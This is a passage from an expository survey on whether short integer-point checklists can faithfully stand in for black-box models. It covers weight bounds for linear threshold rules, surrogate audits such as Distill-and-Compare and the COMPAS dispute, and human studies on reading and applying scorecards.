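| De and colleagues | $\sqrt{n}\cdot (1/\epsilon)^{O(\log^2(1/\epsilon))}$ |

The $O$ hides a constant factor, and $\tilde O$ also hides logarithmic factors. If we ignore these factors, halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the exponent by 4 in the first bound but by only about 1.6 in the second. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the weights in all three bounds grow only as a power of the number of items, whereas for exact agreement they can grow faster than exponentially.

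Servedio's proof explains why rounding usually does so little harm. For any chosen margin, a rounded rule can disagree with the original only if the rounding errors add up to more than that margin or the original total was within that margin of the threshold. Suppose there are 100 items and rounding changes each weight by at most 0.05. The errors could add up to 5, but if each is equally likely to raise or lower the total, their sum has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. When many weights are similar in size, the totals are well spread out, so few cases lie close to the threshold. When the weights shrink quickly, as in number comparison, the proof drops the small ones instead. In the remaining case, it rounds the small weights and finds new whole numbers for the few large ones.

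The factor of $\sqrt n$ is unavoidable. Suppose a clinic accepts a patient if at least 51 of 100 items apply and the patient has consented. If each item is worth 1 point, an exact card must give consent 50 points and set the threshold at 101, so that no patient is accepted without it. With random answers, the 100 items total about 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and they reach 61 only 1.8% of the time. A card that gives consent 10 points and sets the threshold at 61 therefore disagrees with the exact rule in only 0.9% of cases. Servedio proves that for a rule of this type, the largest weight must grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$ even if the card may disagree with the rule on 10% of cases. De and colleagues also cite a lower bound of $(1/\epsilon)^{\Omega(\log\log(1/\epsilon))}$, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor, so their result leaves little room for improvement.

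Their method finds the points from $n + 1$ numbers, which are the share of cases that the original accepts and the correlation of each of the $n$ items with its decisions. A theorem from 1961 shows that, on random inputs, no other yes/no rule shares these numbers with a given linear threshold function. They therefore identify a linear original completely, but the correlations reveal nothing about parity because its decisions are uncorrelated with every single item.

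### Some linear rules need many items

Small points don't make a checklist short. Diakonikolas and Servedio show that the number of items needed depends on the *total influence* of the rule. The influence of an item is the probability that changing its answer changes the decision, and the total influence, $\text{Inf}(f)$, is the sum over all items. They prove that every linear threshold function agrees with another one on all but a share $\epsilon$ of random cases, using at most

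$$\text{Inf}(f)^2 \cdot \text{poly}(1/\epsilon)$$

items, where $\text{poly}(1/\epsilon)$ is some fixed power of $1/\epsilon$.

Number comparison has a total influence of about 2 however many digits there are, because each digit matters half as often as the one before. A few items are enough. A majority vote, such as a rule that accepts when at least 51 of 101 items apply, is at the other extreme. Flipping any one item changes the decision about 8% of the time, so the total influence is about 8. Its square is about 65, which is already a large share of the 101 items even before applying the second factor.

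The majority vote is itself a checklist, with 1 point per item, but no short checklist approximates it well. The best five-item rule takes a majority vote of any five items and agrees with the full vote on only 58% of random cases. Servedio shows that, in large votes, even a rule that uses nearly half the items disagrees with the majority more than 20% of the time. A network that combined weak evidence from hundreds of unrelated features would be equally hard to summarise.

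Real features are usually correlated, which helps a short checklist match the full vote. If every pair among the 101 items had a correlation of 0.3, five items would agree with the full vote about 81% of the time, according to a normal approximation. Correlation may be one reason Jung and colleagues' five-feature rules did as well as regressions on all the features.

### Cases that don't resemble coin flips

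These theorems cover only originals that are linear threshold functions, so they don't show how well a checklist can match a random forest that has learned interactions. They also don't guarantee that five items with points up to 3 will be enough. Because their constants are hidden, a builder can't use them to calculate how large a checklist must be to reach, say, 95% fidelity.

Diakonikolas and Servedio's bound on weights also depends on the assumption about random inputs. They extend it to independent items that apply with different probabilities, as long as no probability is close to 0 or 1, and to some mildly dependent items. They also show that it can't hold for every population. Their counterexample uses only $n + 1$ different cases, all equally common, and a linear rule that no card with small points can match on all of them. A card could still match the rule on all but one case, so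 the counterexample rules out near-perfect fidelity but not good fidelity.

Rules can be harder to reproduce when only a few items apply to each case. Long and Servedio give the example of search queries, each of which contains only a few of the possible words, in *On the Weight of Halfspaces over Hamming Balls*. They study a rule built from exceptions to exceptions: reject by default, accept if A applies, but reject if B applies, but accept if C applies, and so on. Each new exception has to outweigh all the earlier items that point the other way. With a threshold of 1, the smallest points that work are 1, −1, 2, −3, 5, −8 and so on, growing in size to 55 for the tenth item and 6,765 for the twentieth.

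On coin-flip inputs this rule is easy to approximate, because the last exception applies half the time and the last five settle 97% of cases. If at most three items apply to each case, the last few exceptions rarely come up, and the earlier ones matter much more. When at most $k$ items can apply, for a fixed $k$ of at least 3, Long and Servedio prove that approximating the rule requires weights of at least

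$$k^{\Omega\left(1/\epsilon^{1/(k-1)}\right)}.$$

For $k = 3$, the exponent grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so cutting the permitted disagreement to a quarter doubles the exponent. They also prove that when $k$ is small compared with $n$, weights of $k^{O(k/\epsilon)}$ are enough for any linear rule on such cases, however many items there are in total.

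## Can a checklist agree with a model and still misdescribe it?

A checklist can match nearly all of a model's decisions and still rely on a feature that the model ignores. This can happen whenever two features usually occur together. Suppose the clinic's network flags every patient who needs an interpreter and uses nothing else. A surrogate checklist flags every patient who registered within the past year. Many of the new patients have recently moved to the country, so the two groups overlap:

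| | Registered within the past year | Registered earlier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needs an interpreter** | 175 | 25 | 200 |
| **Needs no interpreter** | 25 | 775 | 800 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The network and the checklist agree on 175 + 775 = 950 of 1,000 patients, so fidelity is 95%. Balanced fidelity is 92%. Changing only the interpreter field in every record reverses all 1,000 of the network's decisions and none of the checklist's, so the two agree on only 5% of the edited records.

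If the law forbids the clinic from basing decisions on a patient's language, an evaluator who trusted the checklist would wrongly clear the network. The evaluator could just as easily accuse the clinic of breaking the law when it hadn't, if the network used the registration date and the checklist used the interpreter field.

The two rules give different answers only for the 50 patients who have one feature without the other, and a test sample of 100 would contain about five of them. If the two features always coincided, no number of real records could distinguish the rules, and the evaluator would have to edit some. Tredowicz and colleagues did this with photographs, and when an edit changed the classifier's decision, their cards' decisions rarely changed to match.

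When the features sometimes differ, an evaluator can fit two checklists, one that can use the suspected feature and one that can't. Here the first would reach 100% fidelity and the second 95%. This gap suggests that the network uses the interpreter field but doesn't prove it, because the field could be standing in for something missing from the records. If there were no gap, the comparison wouldn't show whether the network uses the field.

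The meaning of "uses" also matters. A network whose decisions depended only on registration dates would still flag 87.5% of the patients who need an interpreter and 3% of the others. Changing the interpreter field would never change its decision, but the two groups would get very different treatment. An evaluator needs to know whether the rule forbids basing decisions on the field itself or treating the two groups differently.

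Feature swaps like this occur in fitted models. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) reports two rules for diagnosing breast cancer that share two conditions. The third condition limits "radius error" in one rule and "area error" in the other. Both rules pick out exactly the same patients and have almost the same weight. This swap is harmless because both features describe the size of the tumour, whereas a swap between language and registration date would not be.

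### Distill-and-Compare

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) carried out the fullest audit of this kind in *Distill-and-Compare*. They assumed the evaluator can't send new cases to the black box and has only a table of past cases with some of their features, their scores and their true outcomes. They trained two transparent models on this table, a *mimic model* to predict the black box's scores and an *outcome model* to predict the true outcomes.

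Neither is a checklist. Both are additive models, which give each feature a curve instead of a few whole-number points:

$$\text{total} = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots + f_n(x_n).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $f_j(x_j)$ is the contribution of feature $j$. Extra terms for pairs of features are optional. The total is the predicted score in the mimic model and the log-odds of the outcome in the outcome model. Because both models have the same form and learn from the same cases, Tan and colleagues can subtract one curve from the other:

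$$\Delta_j(x_j) = f_j^{\text{mimic}}(x_j) - f_j^{\text{outcome}}(x_j).$$

If $\Delta_j$ for age is positive at 25, the black box appears to score 25-year-olds as riskier than the outcomes justify. A confidence interval shows whether the difference could be noise. The subtraction is meaningful only if scores and outcomes are on comparable scales, so Tan and colleagues first adjusted two of the four scores they studied.

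| Risk score | What it predicts | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-Frisk | Whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon | The mimic recovered the known formula |
| Chicago Police | Whether a person will be involved in a shooting | The mimic gave weight only to the features the police say they use |
| Lending Club | Whether a borrower will default | The score reacted less than defaults did to mortgages in 2007–08 |
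| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend | The score departed from outcomes for some ages, for race and for gender |

The first two audits tested the method on scores whose workings were at least partly public. The Stop-and-Frisk score is an integer checklist, with 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Given 126,457 stops with 40 features each, the mimic recovered those three weights and gave every other feature zero. The Chicago police say their score uses eight of the 16 features in the data. The mimic gave no weight to the other eight, which include race and sex, although those eight were informative in the outcome model. So a surrogate needn't pick up substitutes when the data contain the features that the original model uses.

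For COMPAS, the mimic and outcome models matched on the effect of prior offences. But compared with the recorded outcomes, the mimic overstated risk for African-American defendants and for women, and understated it for white defendants and for men. It also rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk, while the outcome model rated them as the highest risk. Tan and colleagues list several possible causes, including thin data (only 3% of the defendants were 18 to 20) and features missing from the records. They also warn that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

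Fidelity was poor, too. On COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10, the mimic's typical error was about 2 points, and a random forest did no better. Tan and colleagues suspected missing features and devised a test for them. Suppose COMPAS takes account of drug use, drug use also predicts rearrest, and the records omit it. Both models will then tend to be wrong about the same people. The test therefore measures the correlation between the two sets of errors,

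$$r = \text{corr}\big(|S - \hat S|,\; |O - \hat O|\big),$$

where $S$ is the black box's score, $O$ is the true outcome, and $\hat S$ and $\hat O$ are the two models' predictions. For COMPAS the 95% interval for $r$ was 0.10 to 0.13, while for the other three scores it included zero or came very close. A shortage of cases doesn't explain the poor fit, because 3,000 more defendants reduced the mimic's error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

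The test can detect a missing feature only if the feature also predicts the outcome, and this limitation matters for forbidden features. If a score penalised people for something irrelevant to reoffending and absent from the records, the outcome model would have no matching errors, and the correlation could stay near zero.

### The dispute over COMPAS and race

ProPublica had earlier fitted a regression to COMPAS scores, found a large coefficient for race and concluded that the score was biased against African-American defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduced the coefficient but rejected the conclusion. COMPAS draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire, and the public data lack all 22 items on work, education and drug use. A surrogate fitted without those answers will use whatever correlates with them. Rudin and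 colleagues apply this objection to every reconstruction from ProPublica's features, including one that used a generalised additive model, the same type of model that Tan and colleagues used.

Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of age. People with no criminal history should have the lowest score possible at their age, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should trace the age component. The edge was curved, although the documentation describes a straight line and ProPublica's regression assumed one. After subtracting the curve, they predicted the rest of the score with and without race. Adding race reduced the error of boosted trees only from 0.520 to 0.506. Each surrogate that used race had a counterpart that did almost as well without it.

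Researchers have concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, but this rests on assumptions about the age component that only the company that makes COMPAS could check. They have a stronger case that an accurate surrogate's use of race doesn't prove that the original model uses it.

Tan and colleagues wouldn't necessarily disagree, because they were asking a different question. They deliberately include race in the mimic, even when the black box never receives it, because a model can absorb racial bias through income, education or other correlated features. A race curve that isn't flat may reveal unequal treatment, but it can't show how the inequality arises unless the data include everything the score uses.

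### Later audits and translations

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, found the same ambiguity in an audit of Amazon's product rankings. The news organisation The Markup had trained a random forest to imitate the rankings. In their analysis of that forest, the most important features were whether the product was from an Amazon brand and how many reviews it had. A second forest with different settings was just as accurate (69%) but gave the features different importance. Amazon could therefore blame any unfavourable finding on the choice of surrogate.

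Their own method fits one additive formula directly to the rankings and counts a feature as important if knowing it helps predict them. It also drew attention to products sold by Amazon itself, which the earlier analysis had missed. But a feature can predict a decision without causing it. In the clinic example, this method would rate the registration date as important because the date predicts the network's decisions well, even though the network does not use it.

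Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, combine the black box and the outcomes in one model. A nomogram is a chart for adding up points, like a scorecard with curves. The shape of each curve comes from the black box, and the true outcomes determine which curves stay and how much weight each one gets. Using data on 50,356 heart transplants, they translated five models that predict death within a year. Each nomogram kept at least 90% of its source's advantage over chance, which would mean an AUC of at least 68% for a source with an AUC of 70%.

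Such a nomogram is a candidate to replace the black box. It is less suitable for auditing the black box, because effects that don't help to predict deaths tend to drop out, even if they change the black box's decisions. An unjustified use of a forbidden feature is one such effect. Pigot and colleagues state that they don't aim to reproduce the black box's estimates.

### Who should fit the surrogate

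*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) shows that a surrogate can agree closely with a model and still look fairer than the model is. A fidelity figure from the company that sells the model is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate describes the model accurately. The evaluator should fit the surrogate and choose the test cases.

Predictive multiplicity leaves room to choose among explanations. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) points out that when near-best models disagree about which features matter, whoever chooses the model also chooses the explanation, without losing performance. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues similarly that explanations of single decisions can help engineers who share a goal with their users, but are of little use when the parties' interests conflict, where outside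 examination may work better.

An evaluator's choice of surrogate is open to challenge too, as the Amazon audit shows. The evaluator can respond by reporting what a range of good surrogates have in common. If every checklist with at least 97% fidelity needs the interpreter field, the clinic can't attribute that result to the evaluator's choice of checklist. If some need it and others don't, the evaluator should report that and look for more informative cases.

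The most informative cases are those in which the suspected feature and its likely substitutes predict different outcomes. A random sample may contain few of them, so the evaluator should seek them out or create them by editing realistic records. Testing edited records requires permission to query the model. Rawal and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lets regulators see a system's outputs on existing data but doesn't always let them obtain outputs on new inputs. Without that right, a regulator may be unable to tell which of two features the model uses when the two nearly always occur together.

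An outsider may learn a great deal about a model by querying it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump at a cut-off. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, audited each copy three times, seeing only the copy's predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the copy with the smallest reversed effect.

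The auditor's surrogates were also faithful, explaining an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores. But they had a median of 128 terms, far too many for a checklist. The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their test, mostly because the effects were real but small. The instructions had named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the result may not extend to unanticipated flaws. A simple script written for the same three kinds found all 24.

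### Rudin's case for using the readable rule itself

A clinic could avoid the risk of a surrogate misdescribing its model by making decisions with the checklist itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for this wherever decisions seriously affect people's lives. Rudin, who also helped to develop SLIM and RiskSLIM, reasons that a surrogate that always agrees with the original model makes the original unnecessary, while one that sometimes disagrees misdescribes the original in those cases, and nobody knows in advance which cases they are.

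According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), some surrogate methods require the surrogate to equal the original on every input in a chosen domain. If that domain includes every combination of features, the clinic's mistake can't happen, because changing the interpreter field would have to affect both rules in the same way. If it includes only the combinations found in real records, the surrogate can still substitute one feature for another that always has the same value in those records.

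Rudin also argues that even near-perfect agreement doesn't show which features a model uses. If a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, its surrogate might predict it from race, because race correlates with both. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. The name suits a surrogate checklist, since fidelity measures how well the checklist summarises the model's decisions.

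The argument also depends on Rudin's claim that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the data has meaningful features. For example, a list of three rules predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It had similar error rates to COMPAS on the Florida data. Short rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 5% of forms with five entries.

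Multiplicity makes surrogates hard to trust, but it also makes a good readable model plausible. If many different models predict about equally well on a given task, one of them may well be readable. This isn't guaranteed, so someone still has to search for a readable model that predicts well.

Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would make companies report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends readable models as the default for many such decisions, for instance when outcomes are noisy and readable models have done well on similar problems.

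### Replies to Rudin

Readable models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 91.7% for a black box, 90.0% for a readable additive model, and 89.5% for a predictor built from explanations of the black box. The paper argues that a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and leaves little unexplained. But it concedes that unfaithful explanations could produce a good predictor for the wrong reasons.

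The size of the gap depends on what counts as readable. Over 12 datasets in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, an additive model had the highest average AUC, 85.3%, ahead of boosted trees at 83.8%, but inspecting all of it meant reading about 13,600 conditions on average. A more compact model, with an average of 72 conditions, reached 83.0%. Rudin's claim that transparency doesn't reduce accuracy holds up better for models someone could inspect in principle than for rules that fit on a card. In the tests by Jung and colleagues, five-feature checklists trailed random forests by five points.

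A second reply concerns models that already exist. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that people can explain legacy or inaccessible systems only after the fact. An evaluator whom a court asks about COMPAS can't answer by designing a better score. Rudin's advice is for those who build, buy or regulate models, so the evaluator of an existing model still has the same problem. The evaluator can still follow the weaker proposal by fitting a checklist to the true outcomes and reporting how much accuracy the black box adds.

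Images pose a different problem because a photograph doesn't come with yes/no items. Rudin proposes building networks that decide by comparing parts of images. One such network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by comparing its head, throat and feathers with those in training photographs and adding up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. Unlike the points on a surrogate card, the similarities determine the network's decision. But a neural network still computes the similarities, so a reader can check the addition without knowing why the network treats two patches of feathers as alike.

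*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) rejects the demand that an explanation match its model exactly. Doctors often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and scientists learn from models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when it highlighted parts of the X-ray than when it gave no explanation. They also argue that an approximate explanation is useful if it helps people predict how a model's output will change when its inputs change.

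That last standard is reasonable for checklists, but ordinary fidelity doesn't test it. Someone who had memorised the clinic's surrogate would correctly predict 95% of the network's decisions, but would be wrong every time when asked what would happen if a patient no longer needed an interpreter.

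## Can evaluators read, apply and check a checklist?

People seem to read short checklists easily, but they often make mistakes when they apply one. There is little evidence that a surrogate checklist helps them catch a model's errors. Suppose an evaluator has a surrogate card for the clinic's network. The evaluator then needs four separate abilities:

| Ability | Example question | Where the answer lies |
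|---|---|---|
| Reading | Does booking five weeks ahead make a phone call more likely? | On the card |
| Applying | Does Ben's total reach the threshold? | On the card and in Ben's record |
| Predicting | Would the network flag Ben? | In the network |
| Checking | For which patients does the card or the network give a bad answer? | Partly outside both |

Errors in applying and predicting combine. If the evaluator reaches the card's decision for a share $a$ of patients, the card's fidelity is $f$, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the evaluator predicts the network correctly for a share

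$$af + (1-a)(1-f).$$

With both at 90%, that is 82%. The second term covers the 1% of patients for whom the two errors cancel out.

### Reading a card

Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people the pruned equation, directional rule, scorecard and tally for two of their tasks, loan default and account fraud. When asked how a stated condition affected the prediction, participants answered correctly 92–100% of the time. They did this well even with the equation, so the question was probably too easy to show which form people understand best.

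The respondents rated all three simpler forms as easier than the equation. They disagreed about which form they would use:

| Preferred form | Finance and risk staff (14) | AI researchers (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Equation | 14% | 10% |

Each respondent chose once per task, so the 57% is 16 of 28 choices. They saw no performance figures and didn't know that the scorecards and tallies predicted far less well than the directional rule.

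They also couldn't have applied most of what they read. For example, the cards gave points for a "low" purchase value without stating an amount. The directional rule multiplies and divides the measured values, but the sentence describing it only listed the conditions that point to fraud or default, as if all of them had to hold. Some people may have preferred this rule because the sentence left out the arithmetic.

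An evaluator can also read a checklist correctly and be misled about the equation it stands in for. The fraud card gives 5 points if many accounts share the internet address, 2 if many share the device, 1 if an indicator for sex equals 1, and 1 for a low purchase value. It flags totals of at least 8. The matching tally flags an account only if all four conditions hold, so it never flags anyone whose sex indicator is 0. An evaluator would rightly conclude that sex is decisive in the tally. But in the original equation, switching the sex indicator changes the score by only about 7%, while going from the least to the most shared address multiplies it by almost 48.

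### AgentScore and the clinicians' preferences

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues designed AgentScore to produce checklists that doctors can remember and use at the bedside. Each checklist has at most six items, each worth one point. Three language-model agents (here GPT-5 with different instructions) and an ordinary program build the checklist together.

The first agent gets a description of the task, the names of the features and summary statistics, but no individual records. It proposes items in a fixed format. The program keeps an item only if its AUC on its own is at least 60% and it doesn't largely duplicate an earlier one. To measure duplication, it uses

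$$J_+(r, r') = \frac{|c_r \cap c_{r'}|}{|c_r \cup c_{r'}|},$$

where $c_r$ is the set of patients who had the outcome and to whom item $r$ applies. If two items each apply to 100 such patients and share 90 of them, the overlap is 90/110, or 0.82.

A second agent rejects items that make no clinical sense, but it can't add or change any. A third assembles a checklist from the remaining items and revises it as the program reports how well each version performs. The program then chooses the threshold that maximises the share of positive cases flagged plus the share of negative cases not flagged. Checklists written by a single language model without this testing had a mean AUC of 59%, compared with 71% for the full method.

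One of the resulting lists predicts which intensive-care patients will need drugs to raise their blood pressure. It flags a patient if at least two of these apply:

- The patient is on a breathing machine.
- Heart rate divided by mean blood pressure is at least 1.5.
- Blood urea nitrogen is at least 25 mg/dL.
- The white-cell count is in the top quarter.

The second item is a combined item of the kind that can capture an interaction.

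Items worth equal points don't always have equal influence. A checklist for cystic fibrosis gives one point if a patient's lung function is at most 50% of the expected value and another if it is at most 30%. The threshold is 2 points, so a patient at 28% reaches it on lung function alone. A reader who looked only at the points column could miss this.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked 18 clinicians from six countries to compare four of these checklists with cards made by FasterRisk. They didn't reveal which method had made which card, and they told the clinicians to assume that both predicted equally well.

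| Question | AgentScore | FasterRisk |
|---|---|---|
| Which better matches the reasoning in clinical guidelines? | 85% | 15% |
| Which would be easier to use at the bedside? | 71% | 29% |
| Which would you prefer to deploy? | 81% | 19% |

The percentages come from 72 judgements, four from each of 18 clinicians. Half of the clinicians gave the same answer about deployment for all four pairs, so the evidence is closer to 18 independent opinions than to 72. When asked for an overall preference, 12 clinicians chose AgentScore, one chose FasterRisk and five chose neither.

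The clinicians criticised FasterRisk items worth 3 or 5 points because they would require mental arithmetic. In the accuracy tests, however, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues limited FasterRisk to points of −1 and +1. The clinicians apparently saw different FasterRisk cards from those tested for accuracy, so the preference and accuracy results may not apply to the same cards.

The clinicians also said they would trust an AI-generated score more if someone had validated it on 50,000 patients elsewhere (4.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 without that condition). Nobody asked them to score a patient, so the review measured their preferences rather than their ability to use a score.

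### Applying a card to a new case

Hospital nurses convert pulse, blood pressure and other signs into points and add them up to get an early warning score, which helps them spot patients who are getting worse. *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* cites a hospital where more than 20% of the totals were wrong while staff were introducing such a score, and another study in which error rates depended on the score's complexity. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* reviews a study by Kolic and colleagues that found wrong totals for 18.9% of patients.

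The same review describes a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses worked out the score correctly. However, 53% of the trained nurses measured the patient's breathing rate, compared with 25% of untrained nurses, so training in the score may have improved nurses' attention to the patient.

People also make mistakes when scoring individual items. In *Critical Care Nurses Inadequately Assess SAPS II Scores of Very Ill Patients*, nurses overestimated low totals on an intensive-care score and underestimated high ones. They often misscored blood pressure and heart rate, which the score divides into five and four bands respectively. A card with one yes/no item per fact should be easier to score. A wrong total changes a decision only if the error moves it across the threshold. For example, Ana still gets her phone call if the receptionist gives her 4 points instead of 5.

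Tredowicz and colleagues tested thirty volunteers on three surrogate cards, one each for image classifiers that detected prairie chickens, beagles and school buses. The volunteers were not told what any of the classifiers detected. For each card they saw six solved examples, with the groups in colour and the points added up. They then predicted the classifier's answer for eight new photographs.

| Type of photograph | Number | Card | Classifier | Volunteers answering "yes" |
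|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | 9 | yes | yes | 79% |
| Similar object, accepted by both | 3 | yes | yes | 63% |
| Similar object, accepted by the card only | 3 | yes | no | 70% |
| Similar object, rejected by both | 6 | no | no | 47% |
| Other object of the same general kind | 3 | no | no | 54% |

The volunteers matched the classifiers on 60.4% of the photographs, and guessing would have matched them on 50%. Anyone who applied the cards perfectly would have matched the classifiers on 21 of 24 photographs, or 87.5%. The photographs chosen made the task hard, because similar objects were far more common than in a random sample. But the cards' mistakes explain only 12.5 points of the shortfall from full agreement. The other 27 points came from the volunteers, whose answers matched the cards' on only about 65% of the photographs.

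Where the card disagreed with the classifier, the volunteers matched the classifier only 30% of the time. Tredowicz and colleagues conclude that they followed the card. That is plausible, but the volunteers answered "yes" to these photographs 70% of the time, not much more than the 65% for all photographs. A better comparison is with the similar objects that both the card and the classifier rejected, where 47% of answers were "yes". The difference suggests that the volunteers noticed the parts that earn points, or at least a general resemblance to the examples, but it rests on only three photographs.

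The overall score can't show whether anyone learned the rule, because a volunteer who worked out that the hidden category was "beagle", ignored the points and could tell beagles from similar dogs would also have matched the classifier on seven of the eight photographs. No comparison group saw the examples without the card. The volunteers' confidence had almost no correlation with their number of correct answers, so it can't show whether they learned the rule either. Tredowicz and colleagues call a readable rule "a design step toward human learning, not evidence of it".

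### Predicting a model from its weights

Tabular data lists the items, so people don't have to find them in a photograph. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict a small neural network's decisions about wines or mushrooms from six facts about each. One group learned from the weights of a surrogate logistic regression, another from a surrogate decision tree, and a third from a mixture of both. The researchers chose cases so that each surrogate matched the network on 90% of them. They showed the explanation in some trials and hid it in others.

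People given the weights did not predict the network's decisions significantly better, in the statistical sense, when the weights were visible than when they were hidden. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that weights are easy to remember. However, participants also saw the network's answer after each prediction and may have learned mainly from those answers. The study can't rule this out because every group received an explanation. On mushrooms, people who could see the weights predicted only 65.6% of the network's decisions, although following the surrogate exactly would have given 90%. The tree group reached 78.7% when the tree was visible. On wines, the weights group did better than the tree group when both explanations were hidden (72.3% against 63.9%).

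The participants had to multiply measured values by factors, which is harder than adding small whole numbers, so people might do better with a checklist. But all 340 participants had passed a comprehension test that another 300 people failed. The near-perfect reading scores in the finance study may therefore reflect its respondents' professional background more than the ability of readers in general.

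The participants also had to change one fact about a case to reverse the network's decision. On wines, 43.6% of attempts succeeded with the weights and 26.8% with the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' simulations suggest that some failures were due to the surrogates, because their decision boundaries often differed from the network's, so an edit that reversed the surrogate's decision might not reverse the network's.

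A more faithful explanation doesn't necessarily help people predict a classifier's decisions better. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs with highlighted sections that supposedly determined a simulated classifier's decision. They varied how much of the highlighting overlapped with the section that mattered. People predicted worse at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the result at 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well. The experiment didn't involve checklists, and overlap isn't the same as fidelity, but the results suggest that a small gain in fidelity may make no difference to the reader.

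Some participants accurately predicted the classifier's decisions but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what it was using. An evaluator could likewise predict a network's decisions well but give the wrong reason for them.

### Noticing mistakes

Transparency can make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same predictions for all the ordinary ones, so only the presentation of the model differed.

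In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, were the best at guessing its predictions. They didn't follow the model more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box did, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

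The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices divided by ten to match the rest of the country, had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The weights may have distracted people from the odd layout, or people who could guess the model's high price may have become anchored to it. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, participants didn't guess the model's prediction, but those who saw the weights again corrected the model less, so anchoring on such guesses can't be the whole explanation. When a message warned participants about the unusual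 combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the groups no longer differed significantly.

These participants were members of the public using a model, not evaluators looking for faults in one. Still, the results suggest two precautions when checking decisions with a card: judging the case before adding up the points, and having software mark unusual cases.

An evaluator can also look for faults before seeing any cases. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the experiment, they saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they invented an apartment with three. With a black box, they would have needed much more testing to find this weakness. Anyone who reads Jung and colleagues' credit card can also notice that its title seems to contradict its points.

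The evidence that people can read checklists therefore comes from simple comprehension questions and stated preferences, and the evidence that they can check them comes mostly from examples like these. None of these experiments gave people a surrogate checklist for a faulty model and asked them to find the fault. Such a test could follow the design of Liu and Yang's audit, in which a language model searched for planted flaws, but with human evaluators.

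When the card is a surrogate, the original model may not share a fault in the card's points. Someone who read the school-bus card might predict that the classifier mistakes fire engines for school buses, but only the card made that mistake. The evaluator has to run the original model on such a case to find out whether it makes the same mistake.

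## Can a checklist stand in for a language model's judgement?

Developers use language models to grade essays, screen messages for harmful content and decide which of two chatbot answers is better. Researchers call a model used this way a *judge*. In the largest study of the question, a weighted sum of 87 comparisons matched judges' verdicts about 82% of the time. Nobody seems to have published the same test with a short checklist that uses whole-number points.

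A checklist for a judge needs a new kind of item. The receptionist's card works because the clinic's records already hold each patient's age and past appointments. Suppose the clinic also has a language model that judges whether draft replies to patients are fit to send. A draft is text rather than a set of recorded values, so the items must be questions about the text, such as "Does the reply answer the patient's question?" Another language model, or the judge itself, usually has to answer them for every draft. By contrast, AgentScore's answers were available in patient records, and the image cards took their items from inside the classifier.

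### Fitting weights to a judge's verdicts

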